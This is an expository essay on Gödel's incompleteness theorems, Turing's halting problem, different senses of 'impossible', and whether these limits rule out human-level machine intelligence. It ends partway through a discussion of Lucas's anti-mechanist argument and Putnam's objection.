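# Gödel's Theorems, Logical Limits and Whether Machines Can Match Human Intelligence

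## What Gödel and Turing proved

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules can settle every question about whole numbers. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that there are mathematical tasks no computer program can do. Because computers follow fixed rules, some writers have concluded from these theorems that no machine will ever match human intelligence. The question is whether the theorems give any reason to doubt that people can build general machine intelligence.

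Philosophers usually frame the dispute as one about mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could produce everything a human mind can prove. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, lists the attack on mechanism among the best-known philosophical uses of Gödel's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls such uses controversial. Much of the controversy is about the exact conditions of the theorems, and about one "if" in the middle of Gödel's proof that retellings can easily omit.

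### Formal systems

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a machine can check whether a proof is correct. There may be infinitely many axioms, as long as an algorithm can tell whether a formula is an axiom. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas, so checking it takes no understanding of the subject. A program can therefore list everything the system proves by going through every finite string of symbols in order of length and keeping the strings that are proofs. This would be far too slow in practice, but Gödel's and Turing's theorems do not depend on speed.

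Discussions of Gödel's theorems often refer to two systems, Peano Arithmetic and the set theory ZFC. Peano Arithmetic has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. ZFC is far stronger and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more than enough to derive all ordinary mathematics.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either that statement or its negation. Consistency is the minimum requirement, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Soundness is stronger, because false beliefs can be consistent with one another. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example of someone who believes in a giant purple boogeyman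 on the moon. The belief is presumably unsound, but it may be consistent with all of that person's other beliefs about boogeymen.

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the 1920s, assumed that Peano Arithmetic and the other standard systems were complete, and hoped to prove them consistent by elementary, finite reasoning. Gödel was trying to contribute to that programme when he found an obstacle to it.

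### The two incompleteness theorems

> *First incompleteness theorem.* Let F be a consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Then there is a statement of arithmetic that F neither proves nor refutes.

> *Second incompleteness theorem.* If F meets the same conditions and contains slightly more arithmetic, then F does not prove the arithmetical statement that expresses F's consistency.

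The theorems require F to contain very little "basic arithmetic". Seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication are enough for the first theorem, and the usual proofs of the second also need a limited form of induction. F can also be about something other than numbers. Both theorems apply to set theory, for example, because one can translate arithmetic into it.

The first theorem fails if any of its conditions is removed. If F is inconsistent, it is trivially complete, because it proves every statement. Some systems with too little arithmetic are also complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed around 1930 that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for elementary geometry. If the axioms don't have to be listable by a program, one can take every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. The result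 is complete and consistent, but it isn't a formal system, because no machine could check a proof in it.

Adding the statement that F can't prove as a new axiom doesn't make the system complete. A program can still list the enlarged system's axioms, the system still contains arithmetic, and it is still consistent if F is sound and the new axiom is true. So the theorem applies again and yields another statement that the enlarged system can't prove. Logicians call such systems essentially incomplete.

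### Building the sentence G

The proof is constructive and shows how to turn a description of F mechanically into a statement that F can neither prove nor disprove. Logicians call this statement the Gödel sentence of F, or G.

The construction starts by coding formulas as numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel’s Proof Works* uses a simplified scheme in which the symbol 0 has the code 6 and the equals sign has the code 5. The formula 0 = 0 then corresponds to the sequence 6, 5, 6. To pack the sequence into one number, raise the first three primes to those powers and multiply:

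2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000

Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from the number. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method gives it a code too. The choice of scheme doesn't matter, and the step may seem unremarkable to a reader used to computers, which already store every text file as a long number.

Once formulas are coded as numbers, facts about formulas become facts about arithmetic. In the same scheme, the negation sign has the code 1, so a formula begins with a negation sign exactly when its code number is divisible by 2 but not by 4.

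Gödel did the same for proofs, with much more work. Checking a proof is mechanical, and any mechanical check on numbers can be expressed as an arithmetical formula. So there is a formula Prf(x, y) that is true exactly when x is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code y. For any two particular numbers, F proves that the relation holds if it does and that it fails if it doesn't. "The formula with code y is provable" can then be written as "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)", or Prov(y) for short.

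F can confirm that Prov holds for a provable formula by checking the formula's proof. Confirming that Prov fails for an unprovable formula is harder, because F would have to rule out infinitely many candidate proofs, and checking them one at a time would never finish.

What remains is to make a formula that concerns its own code. Consider this formula, which has one variable, y:

*Take the formula with code y, and put the number y in place of its variable. The resulting formula has no proof in F.*

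It has a code of its own; call it n. Now put n in place of y. The result is G:

*Take the formula with code n, and put the number n in place of its variable. The resulting formula has no proof in F.*

But the formula with code n is the one we started from, and putting n in place of its variable gives G. So G is true exactly when G has no proof in F, and F itself proves this equivalence:

G ↔ not Prov(code of G)

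G is an ordinary, though very long, claim that no whole number has a certain arithmetical property. People often gloss it as "I am not provable", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution, because the construction guarantees only that G and the statement that G is unprovable are true or false together. G is not viciously circular either. Gödel pointed out in a footnote to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* that the sentence concerns a formula picked out by a definite calculation, and that only afterwards does this formula turn out to be the sentence itself.

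Suppose F proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof, and F can prove that it is, so F proves Prov(code of G). But F also proves the equivalence above, so from G it derives "not Prov(code of G)", which is a contradiction. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G is true exactly when F does not prove it, G is true.

Consistency alone does not guarantee that F cannot refute G. If F proved not-G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. These claims cannot all be true of the whole numbers, yet no finite number of them contradict one another. Gödel excluded this case with a stronger assumption, which he called ω-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for this assumption by using a different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof". If F proved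 or disproved that sentence, a finite search through the shorter strings would expose a contradiction in F. The first theorem as stated above includes Rosser's improvement.

### "If consistent, then G"

The argument that F cannot prove G is itself a piece of mathematics, and not a difficult piece. It uses facts about codes and proofs that F can express, and reasoning that F can carry out. So one can write it out inside F. The statement "F is consistent" has an arithmetical form too: no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1. Call that statement Cons(F). Gödel sketched how the formalised argument goes, and the result is that F proves

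Cons(F) → G

The second theorem follows. If F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F does not prove. So a consistent F does not prove Cons(F).

F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. Popular accounts often say that a human observer can see from outside F that G is true, while F cannot prove it. But the observer's reasoning, that G has no proof if F is consistent and is therefore true, establishes only the same conditional. To conclude that G is true, the observer also needs the premise that F is consistent, which F cannot prove. An observer with good grounds for this premise has something F lacks, but one who merely assumes it has only matched F. Using the premise can also be mechanical, since a program that works from the axioms of F plus Cons(F) derives G at once.

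Mathematicians often have good grounds for believing that F is consistent. The second theorem concerns only proofs of Cons(F) inside F, and many systems can be proved consistent by other means. Gerhard Gentzen did so for Peano Arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that Peano Arithmetic cannot itself justify. A proof of Cons(F) inside F would not reassure anyone who doubted F, because an inconsistent F would prove every statement, including Cons(F).

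The second theorem also gives an example, cleaner than the boogeyman, of a system that is consistent but unsound. If F is consistent, adding the axiom "F is inconsistent" produces a new system that is also consistent, even though that axiom is false. If the new system contained a contradiction, F could prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. Aaronson calls the new system a "self-hating theory".

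### The halting problem

When Gödel wrote, nobody had an exact definition of "mechanical", and it was unclear how many systems his argument covered. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) supplied the definition that Gödel came to favour. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. Its only operations are to write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its condition. Its current condition and the scanned symbol determine what it does next.

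Turing arrived at this by thinking about a person calculating with pencil and paper, then called a "computer". Such a person distinguishes finitely many symbols, can take in only a limited number at a glance and has finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing argued that a machine of his type could therefore reproduce any such calculation. Several other definitions of "computable" from the same years turned out to be equivalent to his. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture the everyday notion of a mechanical method. It is not a theorem, because that everyday notion is informal.

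A machine's table of instructions is a finite text, so it too has a code number. Turing gave a 47-digit code number for a machine that prints 010101… for ever. A single machine can then take the code number of any other machine as input and imitate it. Turing called this the universal machine, and an ordinary computer running a program works in a similar way.

The halting problem is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. No single program can do this. In his paper, Turing proved closely related results, for instance that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print the symbol 0. The short proof of the halting result that programmers know comes from a letter to *The Computer Journal* by Strachey (1965), who recalled hearing a proof from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and promptly forgetting it.

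Suppose someone has written a tester, T. Given the text of any program R, T returns "true" if R eventually stops and "false" if R runs for ever. Now write this program:

```
program P:
    if T(P) is true, loop for ever
    otherwise, stop
```

If T returns "true" for P, then P loops, and T was wrong. If T returns "false", P stops, and T was wrong again. So no tester is right about every program. (P has to work with its own text, which a programmer can arrange by the same substitution trick that produced G.)

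Machines can follow this proof as well as people can. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a computer program check a version of it, using definitions and intermediate steps they had suggested.

Incompleteness follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem with hardly any coding. Suppose a formal system F is sound, complete and able to express facts about Turing machines. To find out whether a machine M halts, we could list the proofs of F one by one until we reach a proof of either "M halts" or "M never halts". We must eventually reach one because F is complete, and the statement it proves must be true because F is sound. This procedure would solve the halting problem, so no such F exists.

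This argument assumes that F is sound, but the first theorem assumes only that F is consistent. A consistent but unsound F might prove "M halts" for a machine M that runs for ever, and running M would never reveal the error. Aaronson closes this gap by changing the task. A program C must guess whether other programs answer yes or no. C must always answer, and its guess must be right whenever the other program answers, but it may say either if the other program runs for ever. No such C can exist, because it would be wrong about a program P that runs C on P's own text and gives the opposite answer. But a complete and consistent F would make such a C possible. Given any M, C could search for a proof or disproof in F of "M answers yes" and reply accordingly. If M does answer, F can prove what the answer is by tracing the run step by step, and because F is consistent, it cannot also prove the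 contrary. Aaronson notes that Stephen Kleene had essentially this argument in a 1967 textbook.

Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, explains the Gödel sentence in terms of halting. The consistency statement, Cons(F), can also be read this way. Suppose a program lists the theorems of F and stops only if 0 = 1 appears among them. Cons(F) is the claim that this program never stops. If F is consistent, the claim is true, but F does not prove it.

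### Undecidable problems and independent statements

The word "undecidable" has two meanings in the literature. It can describe a family of questions, such as the halting problem, that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. It can also describe a single statement that a given formal system neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's title uses the word in the second sense, as many authors still do. This report uses it only for problems and calls such statements "independent".

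A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Likewise, for any program, some tester correctly determines whether it halts. The tester T fails on the program P, which was built around T, but another tester may well get P right. Turing proved that no single method works for all cases.

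Turing distinguished this result from Gödel's. Gödel had found statements that can be neither proved nor disproved in a certain system. Turing showed that no general method can determine whether a given formula of elementary logic is provable. He connected the two results by explaining that if every formula or its negation were provable, a machine that lists the provable formulas would eventually reach one or the other, and this would be a general method.

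Independence is always relative to a particular system. G is independent of F (assuming F is sound), but F with Cons(F) added as an axiom proves it. Gödel remarked in 1931 that the statements he had constructed always become provable or refutable once one adds suitable higher types, meaning further levels of sets of sets. Rachael Alvir, one of several logicians interviewed for Wolchover's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026), stressed the same point and reads the theorems as showing that mathematics is wider than any one finite list of axioms. Every statement is provable in some system, since one can always adopt it as an axiom, so the common summary that Gödel found "truths that cannot be proved" is wrong as it stands.

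That reason is a little too easy, though, because anyone can add either G or not-G to F. When F is sound, both resulting systems are consistent, but only the one with G is sound. The hard part is having grounds to believe the new axiom. If ZFC doesn't prove an arithmetical truth, mathematicians today could not establish it in a way their colleagues would accept without argument, because ZFC covers all ordinary mathematics. Gödel thought that an endless succession of stronger systems might settle every well-posed question. Alvir considers this still open, and the theorems don't decide it, since each concerns one formal system at a time.

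## Impossible by logic, impossible by physics, too costly, or merely unsolved

Turing's theorem about halting is an impossibility in the strictest sense, since supposing that the tester exists leads to a contradiction. Few of the tasks that people call impossible are impossible in this sense. A task is impossible by logic if its description, including the means it allows, contradicts itself. It is impossible by physics if its description is consistent but doing it would break a law of nature. It is too costly if a method exists but would take more time, memory or energy than anyone will ever have. It is merely unsolved if nobody has found a method or shown that there is none. An argument against human-level AI (a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do) fails if it starts from one kind of impossibility and concludes another.

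### Impossible by logic

The ancient Greeks looked for a way to divide any given angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there is none. Each step with these tools finds a point where lines or circles cross, so every new length comes from earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Dividing a 60° angle into three would produce a length x, the cosine of 20°, that satisfies

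8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

and no number built from whole numbers by those five operations satisfies this equation. The proof covers every possible construction, including those that nobody has thought of, so more ingenuity would not help.

The theorem still allows some angles to be trisected, such as a right angle, because a 30° angle can be constructed with a compass and an unmarked ruler. If the ruler has two marks on it, every angle can be trisected. Draw a circle around the corner O of the angle, with a radius equal to the distance between the marks, and let the sides of the angle meet the circle at A and B. Extend the line AO beyond O. Lay the ruler through B and slide it until one mark is on the circle, at C, and the other is on the extended line, at D. The angle at D is one third of the original.

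To see why, let θ be the angle at D. CD and CO are equal, so triangle DCO also has the angle θ at O. Angle OCB is then 2θ, and because OC and OB are equal, angle OBC is also 2θ. The original angle is the sum of the angles at D and B, which is 3θ.

Even a compass and straightedge can trisect any angle if a small error doesn't matter. Bisecting an angle twice gives a quarter of it, and a quarter plus a sixteenth plus a sixty-fourth, and so on, approaches a third. Five terms of this sum trisect 60° to within 0.02°. Wantzel's theorem rules out only an exact method that works for every angle with these two tools.

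### Impossible by physics

A perpetual motion machine would supply energy forever without drawing any from outside. Its description contains no contradiction, but conservation of energy forbids it. In the lecture *What is Computation?* (Deutsch, 2008), the physicist David Deutsch points out that one cannot escape such a law by changing definitions. The molecules in a glass of water are always moving, so one could call the glass a perpetual motion machine, but it still would not charge a battery.

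A claim that something is physically impossible is only as certain as the physical law behind it. Physicists believed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right until experiments on radioactive decay showed otherwise. Deutsch's *Constructor Theory* (2012) uses this episode to show that experiments can overturn even very general principles. Wantzel's theorem does not face this risk, because its proof does not depend on experiments.

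Computers are physical objects, so physical law limits them too. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k_B T ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about its earlier value has to go somewhere. If it does not go into another part of the memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules. John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation has this cost, but the physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that reversible operations have no such minimum. An example is NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations are enough for any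 computation. Landauer's limit therefore applies to erasing information, and sets no minimum energy for computing as such.

Lloyd also calculated a limit on speed. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. So it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In a volume of one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total number of operations per second. Lloyd doesn't claim that engineers will ever get close to these limits. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the particles and isn't available for computing, and the laptop uses billions of electrons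 to store each bit.

These physical limits apply to brains as well as computers. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, so by Landauer's limit it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Deutsch also argues in his lecture that physics determines what computers can compute. If the laws of motion contained functions such as "does this program halt?", a machine could use them to answer questions that no actual computer can. Turing's theorem would still be true in that universe, because it is about Turing machines, but the claim that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine might be false. Deutsch is right that this is a claim about physics, which matters for the existence argument below.

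### Too costly

Suppose a travelling salesman wants the shortest round trip through 30 cities. From the starting city there are 29 choices for the next stop, then 28, and so on. Since each route can run in either direction, the number of different routes is

29!/2 ≈ 4.4 × 10³⁰

A computer that checked a billion routes per second would need about 140 trillion years, or 10,000 times the age of the universe, to try every route through 30 cities. Better hardware helps less than one might expect. Even if Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer, which runs as fast as physics allows, could check a route in a single operation, it could try every route through 47 cities in a year, but not through 48. In 14 billion years it could finish 53 cities.

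But this is only how long one method takes. William Cook's *In pursuit of the traveling salesman* (2017) describes a faster one from 1962, which takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities. Once the salesman has visited a group of cities and is in the last of them, the best way to finish the trip does not depend on the order of the earlier visits. So for each group and each last city, the computer keeps only the shortest path. At a billion steps per second, this method takes about 16 minutes for 30 cities, but about 400 quadrillion years for 100.

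Practical solvers do far better than this. They start by allowing the salesman to split up, so that half a salesman can take one road and half another. The shortest split trip is easy to compute and can't be longer than the shortest real route, so its length is a lower bound. The solvers then add rules that every real route obeys but the current split trip breaks, and the bound rises. When the bound equals the length of a known route, that route is provably the shortest. Three mathematicians at the RAND Corporation used this idea in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 49 American cities by hand in a few weeks.

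In 2025, Cook and colleagues used it to find the shortest walk to 81,998 bars in South Korea, as reported in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The number of possible routes is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The page also corrects a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. Checking every route would take about that long, but the 1962 method would take about two seconds.

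Most of the effort went into proving that the tour was the shortest possible. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in fast approximate methods, sent back a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest within an hour of receiving the data. A day later Helsgaun had a tour that turned out to be the shortest. Proving this took the team the rest of a three-month project that used about 44 years of processor time.

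Computer scientists call a problem intractable if it can be solved in principle but the computation it requires in the worst case grows too fast for any realistic computer. They usually count a method as fast if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. Nobody knows a fast method for the travelling salesman problem. If one exists, there is also a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, a possibility known as P = NP. Most experts think P = NP is false, but Cook concedes that there is no great theoretical reason for thinking so, only a feeling that it would be "too much to ask". The intractability of the travelling salesman problem is therefore a well-supported conjecture, and in that respect it belongs with the unsolved questions.

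### Merely unsolved

In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered $10,000 for the shortest route through 33 places in the United States. Some people wrote in to say that the problem was impossible. Researchers quoted by Cook called this "an interesting misinterpretation of the state of the art". Karl Menger, who brought the problem to mathematicians' attention in 1930, had said only that nobody knew a rule quicker than trying every order. By 1962 the RAND team had already solved a larger case, and several contestants found what later proved to be the shortest route.

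Trisecting the angle also went unsolved for some two thousand years, until Wantzel proved it impossible. So a long record of failure can end in either a solution or a proof of impossibility. The record is some evidence that a task is hard, especially if many capable people have tried many approaches, but it doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Deutsch observes in *Constructor Theory* that people once argued about whether aeroplanes and nuclear power were possible, and have argued about controlled fusion and quantum computers, and that these disputes have rested more on intuition than on any fundamental theory.

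Deutsch took the same view of AI. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, but that building it must be possible. His claim about progress is now badly out of date, but his claim that AGI is possible never depended on it.

### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch's confidence comes from a general principle about what technology can achieve. *Travelling at the speed of light* (in/congruent, 2023) reproduces the central passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which divides changes to physical objects into three kinds. Some never happen because the laws of nature forbid them, such as sending a signal faster than light. Some, such as the formation of stars, happen by themselves. Others happen only where the right knowledge exists, as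 when engineers turn raw materials into a radio telescope, or when a tree uses the information in its genes to turn air and water into more tree. Deutsch holds that there are no other kinds, so any change that the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge.

If no law forbade some change, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, which in this case would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the change, contradicting the assumption that none did.

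*Constructor Theory* treats a lack of knowledge or wealth as only a local obstacle, which does not make a task impossible. It calls a task possible if performance can get as close to perfect as one likes, since no real machine is perfect. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) keeps this definition, and under it every task is either possible or impossible.

Deutsch accounts for the "too costly" category by including the available resources in the definition of the task. Turning a mass m of hydrogen into a larger mass M of gold is impossible with less energy than (M − m)c² but possible with enough energy, so a graph of the energy needed also shows where the task becomes possible. Similarly, Lloyd's limit makes it physically impossible to try every route through 60 cities within a year on a one-kilogram computer, although finding the shortest route is physically possible.

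Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the complaint that the principle is empty because it only says "if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it". It replies that the principle has substance because it denies that there is any further barrier. This seems right, but the principle doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the knowledge or predict how long the search will take.

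Other critics doubt that people can acquire all the knowledge they would need. The astronomer Martin Rees, in Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, accepts that any process is computable in principle but denies that computing something is the same as understanding it. A few lines of code can draw the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern, yet nobody who sees only the code can picture the result. Rees suspects that some truths are beyond human brains, as Darwinism is beyond a monkey. The science writer John Horgan agrees in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, arguing that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He adds that science is running into physical and economic limits. These objections count against Deutsch's optimism about people but much less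 against machines, and Rees expects that some insights may have to wait for a "post-human intelligence".

The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping". Deutsch's argument depends most on the claim that every regularity has an explanation in the laws of nature, for which he gives no independent argument. Even if the principle is true, it does not identify which tasks the laws forbid, and working out what follows from a known law can be as hard as any other problem in mathematics. The principle does make it fair to expect anyone who says that a technology is impossible to name the law that forbids it.

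### The existence argument

For general intelligence there is more direct evidence that no law forbids it, because people have it. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) gives the short version, that if the brain does it, a machine should be able to do it too. Written out in full, the argument has two stages:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. People are physical systems, and their intelligence comes from physical processes in their bodies.
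3. So the laws of physics permit systems with general intelligence.
4. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes.
5. So some computer program would have general intelligence.

A dualist, who believes that the mind is at least partly non-physical, denies the second premise. If the dualist is right, the argument fails, but this does not show that human-level AI is impossible. A purely physical machine might do the same intellectual work in another way. To rule this out, a dualist would have to show that some of the work cannot be done without the non-physical part of the mind.

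Someone who believes in uncomputable physics, as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose does, can accept everything up to step 3 but denies premise 4. On this view, the brain uses some process that no Turing machine can simulate. No program on an ordinary computer could then match people by simulating a brain, although engineers might still build a different kind of device that uses the same process. Deutsch supports premise 4 by pointing out that the known laws of physics refer only to computable functions. The philosopher John Searle has dismissed the comparison of minds with computers as the latest in a series of metaphors, after steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch replies in the 2012 essay that the comparison is not a metaphor, because the known laws of physics imply that one computer can simulate any physical object.

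Human-level AI is defined here by the work it can do, so a simulated mind could qualify whether or not it is really intelligent. A proof by a simulated mathematician is still a proof, even though a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Whether the simulation would be conscious is a separate question.

A serious objection to the condition "enough time and memory" is that simulating a brain atom by atom might take more computing power than anyone could build. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, which is evidence that general intelligence can run on modest resources. But it is not evidence that a conventional computer could be as efficient, or that people can find the design. Evolution took a very long time to produce brains from naturally occurring materials. One can therefore accept the whole argument and still think designing such a system is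 infeasible, as do some researchers who argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

Deutsch thinks the missing idea cannot be all that complicated. He argues that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the relevant information must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This is suggestive, but those differences modify an ape brain that was already very capable, and engineers do not have such a brain to start from.

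### Five questions about any impossibility claim

The examples so far suggest five questions to ask when someone says that a task is impossible.

1. Does the claim cover all cases together, or this one? Turing's theorem concerns all programs together, not any one program. Scientific American's *Traveling Salesman*, also by Cook, makes the same distinction between solving every instance of the problem and finding the best route through 100,000 particular places.
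2. Is it about the worst case or the typical one? Intractability is a property of the worst cases, and the 81,998 bars were not among them.
3. Which means does it allow? Two marks on a ruler are enough to trisect any angle.
4. Does it require a perfect answer, or one that is good enough? The South Korean tour took an hour to find to within 0.09%, and months to find and prove exactly.
5. Does the limit bind people too? If it does, it cannot be what keeps machines below the human level.

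General intelligence doesn't require the ability to solve every problem, since people can't do that either. The fifth question is therefore also a reply to the suggestion that general intelligence is too good to be true because it would solve everything.

### The halting problem as an argument against AI

Some people on internet forums use the halting problem to argue that nobody could program a human-level AI, even with millions of years to work on it. They reason that programming a machine means fixing how it turns inputs into outputs. An intelligent person, they say, can respond to any answer by asking "why?" again, and no psychological law determines when the person will be satisfied. The programmer would therefore have to supply conditions that determine, for every possible input, when the AI should accept an answer and when it should keep asking. They claim that supplying these conditions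 leads to the halting problem, which no program can solve.

The claim is that a system can compute without being programmable. This doesn't contradict the first stage of the existence argument, because someone who makes the claim can agree that brains compute, and even that an intelligent machine made of silicon is possible. On this view, a hypnotised person is programmable, but only by giving up the freedom to question everything.

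The argument goes wrong when it invokes the halting problem. Turing's theorem rules out a tester that predicts, for every program, whether it will stop. An AI deciding when to stop asking "why?" doesn't need to make such predictions. It only needs to stop or continue, and a rule such as "accept the tenth answer" is trivial to program. That rule is bad, but finding a better one is not the halting problem. Proving that a task is undecidable requires showing that a machine that could do it could also solve the halting problem, and the forum argument contains no such proof.

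Programmers don't have to know in advance what their programs will do. For example, they can write a program that searches the theorems of ZFC for 0 = 1 without first proving that it will never stop.

Even if good judgement about when to stop did require some ability to predict whether a line of questioning will end, the theorem would rule out only a method that always answers and is always right. A program could still handle the cases that usually come up, or be wrong sometimes. It could also give up after an hour or answer "I don't know". People do all of these things. A parent faced with a child's repeated whys eventually says "because it is", without having proved that the questions would never end.

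No program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Nobody has shown that people can do this, and if they can't, the halting problem doesn't prevent machines from matching them. If people can, then human minds exceed every Turing machine and mechanism is false. An argument from the halting problem would need to establish that people have this ability, but the forum argument assumes it.

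## Lucas's argument that a person can outdo any machine

The forum argument lacks a task that a person can do and a given machine provably cannot. John Lucas, a philosopher at Merton College, Oxford, tried to supply one. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false. Turing had discussed a version of the idea in 1950 and thought little of it, but Lucas defended it against many critics for nearly forty years. The Italian journal *Etica & Politica* reprinted much of the exchange in 2003.

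### The contest

Lucas compares the argument to a game in which the mechanist moves first.

1. The mechanist names a machine M and claims that it can do everything Lucas's mind can do.
2. M has finitely many parts and types of operation, so one can write them down as a formal system F. The statements of arithmetic that M can "produce as true" are the ones F proves.
3. M must be able to do simple arithmetic, because Lucas can. It must also be consistent, because an inconsistent machine would produce every statement, and Lucas doesn't.
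4. So F has a Gödel sentence, G, which M cannot produce.
5. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
6. So Lucas can do something that M cannot, and he is not M.
7. The mechanist may name another machine, but the same steps apply to it. So Lucas is not any machine.

Turing had objected that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas claims to have an answer to each machine, and replies that he doesn't need a single answer to all of them. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, although no number is larger than all the others. If some other machine can produce G, that machine is not the one that was supposed to be equivalent to his mind.

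Lucas claims that minds differ from machines, not that they are better. He concedes that the Gödel sentence G is a "niggling, even trivial" matter and that machines may outdo people in nearly every other respect, but one difference is enough for his argument. So even if he is right, a computer might do all the work of a mathematician except assert its own Gödel sentence, and hardly anyone would notice.

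Lucas also allows that people might one day build something complicated enough to answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then say that they had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine. This exception can't apply to an ordinary computer, because it remains a Turing machine however complicated its program is.

### Adding the missing sentence

The obvious repair is to add G to M as a new axiom. Lucas answers that this produces a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. The mechanist might then install what Lucas calls a "Goedelizing operator", a routine that adds G, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. This gives the machine infinitely many new axioms, but the routine is a finite instruction, so the result is still a formal system, with a Gödel sentence that the routine does not add.

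The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas points out that such a machine might adopt not-G. If F is consistent, this false axiom will never lead to a contradiction, so the machine would never drop it. He adds that if the machine chooses its axioms by definite rules, Gödel's method applies to those rules.

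That last claim overlooks machines that retract statements. Gödel's theorem applies to a machine only if a program can list the statements it accepts, and a program may be unable to do this for a machine that retracts some of them. Imagine a program that labels every machine "runs for ever" and changes the label if the machine stops. Its final label is right for every machine, but nobody can tell at any given moment which labels are final. No program can list the final labels, since such a list would solve the halting problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later made the general point that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that revise their answers, as Krajewski (2020) recounts in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*.

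### Whether Lucas can see that G is true

Putnam's best-known objection is to step 5. As explained above, F itself proves "if F is consistent, then G". If that is all Lucas knows, he has only matched the machine. Putnam accuses him of sliding from

*I can see that, if F is consistent, G is true*

to

*If F is consistent, I can see that G is true.*

The second does not follow, because F may be consistent without Lucas being able to tell. Krajewski's example is New Foundations, a set theory that the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. For decades nobody knew whether it was consistent, so even people who followed Gödel's proof did not know whether its Gödel sentence was true. Randall Holmes eventually found a long and difficult consistency proof, which Sky Wilshaw finished checking in 2024 with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

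In *Satan stultified* (1968), Lucas replies that his opponent supplies the missing premise. Anyone who claims that M is equivalent to Lucas must also claim that M is consistent. If there is any doubt, Lucas will ask the mechanist whether M can prove its own Gödel sentence, G. If it can, M is inconsistent and not a model of a mind. If it can't, there is a statement M can't prove, so M is consistent and G is true.

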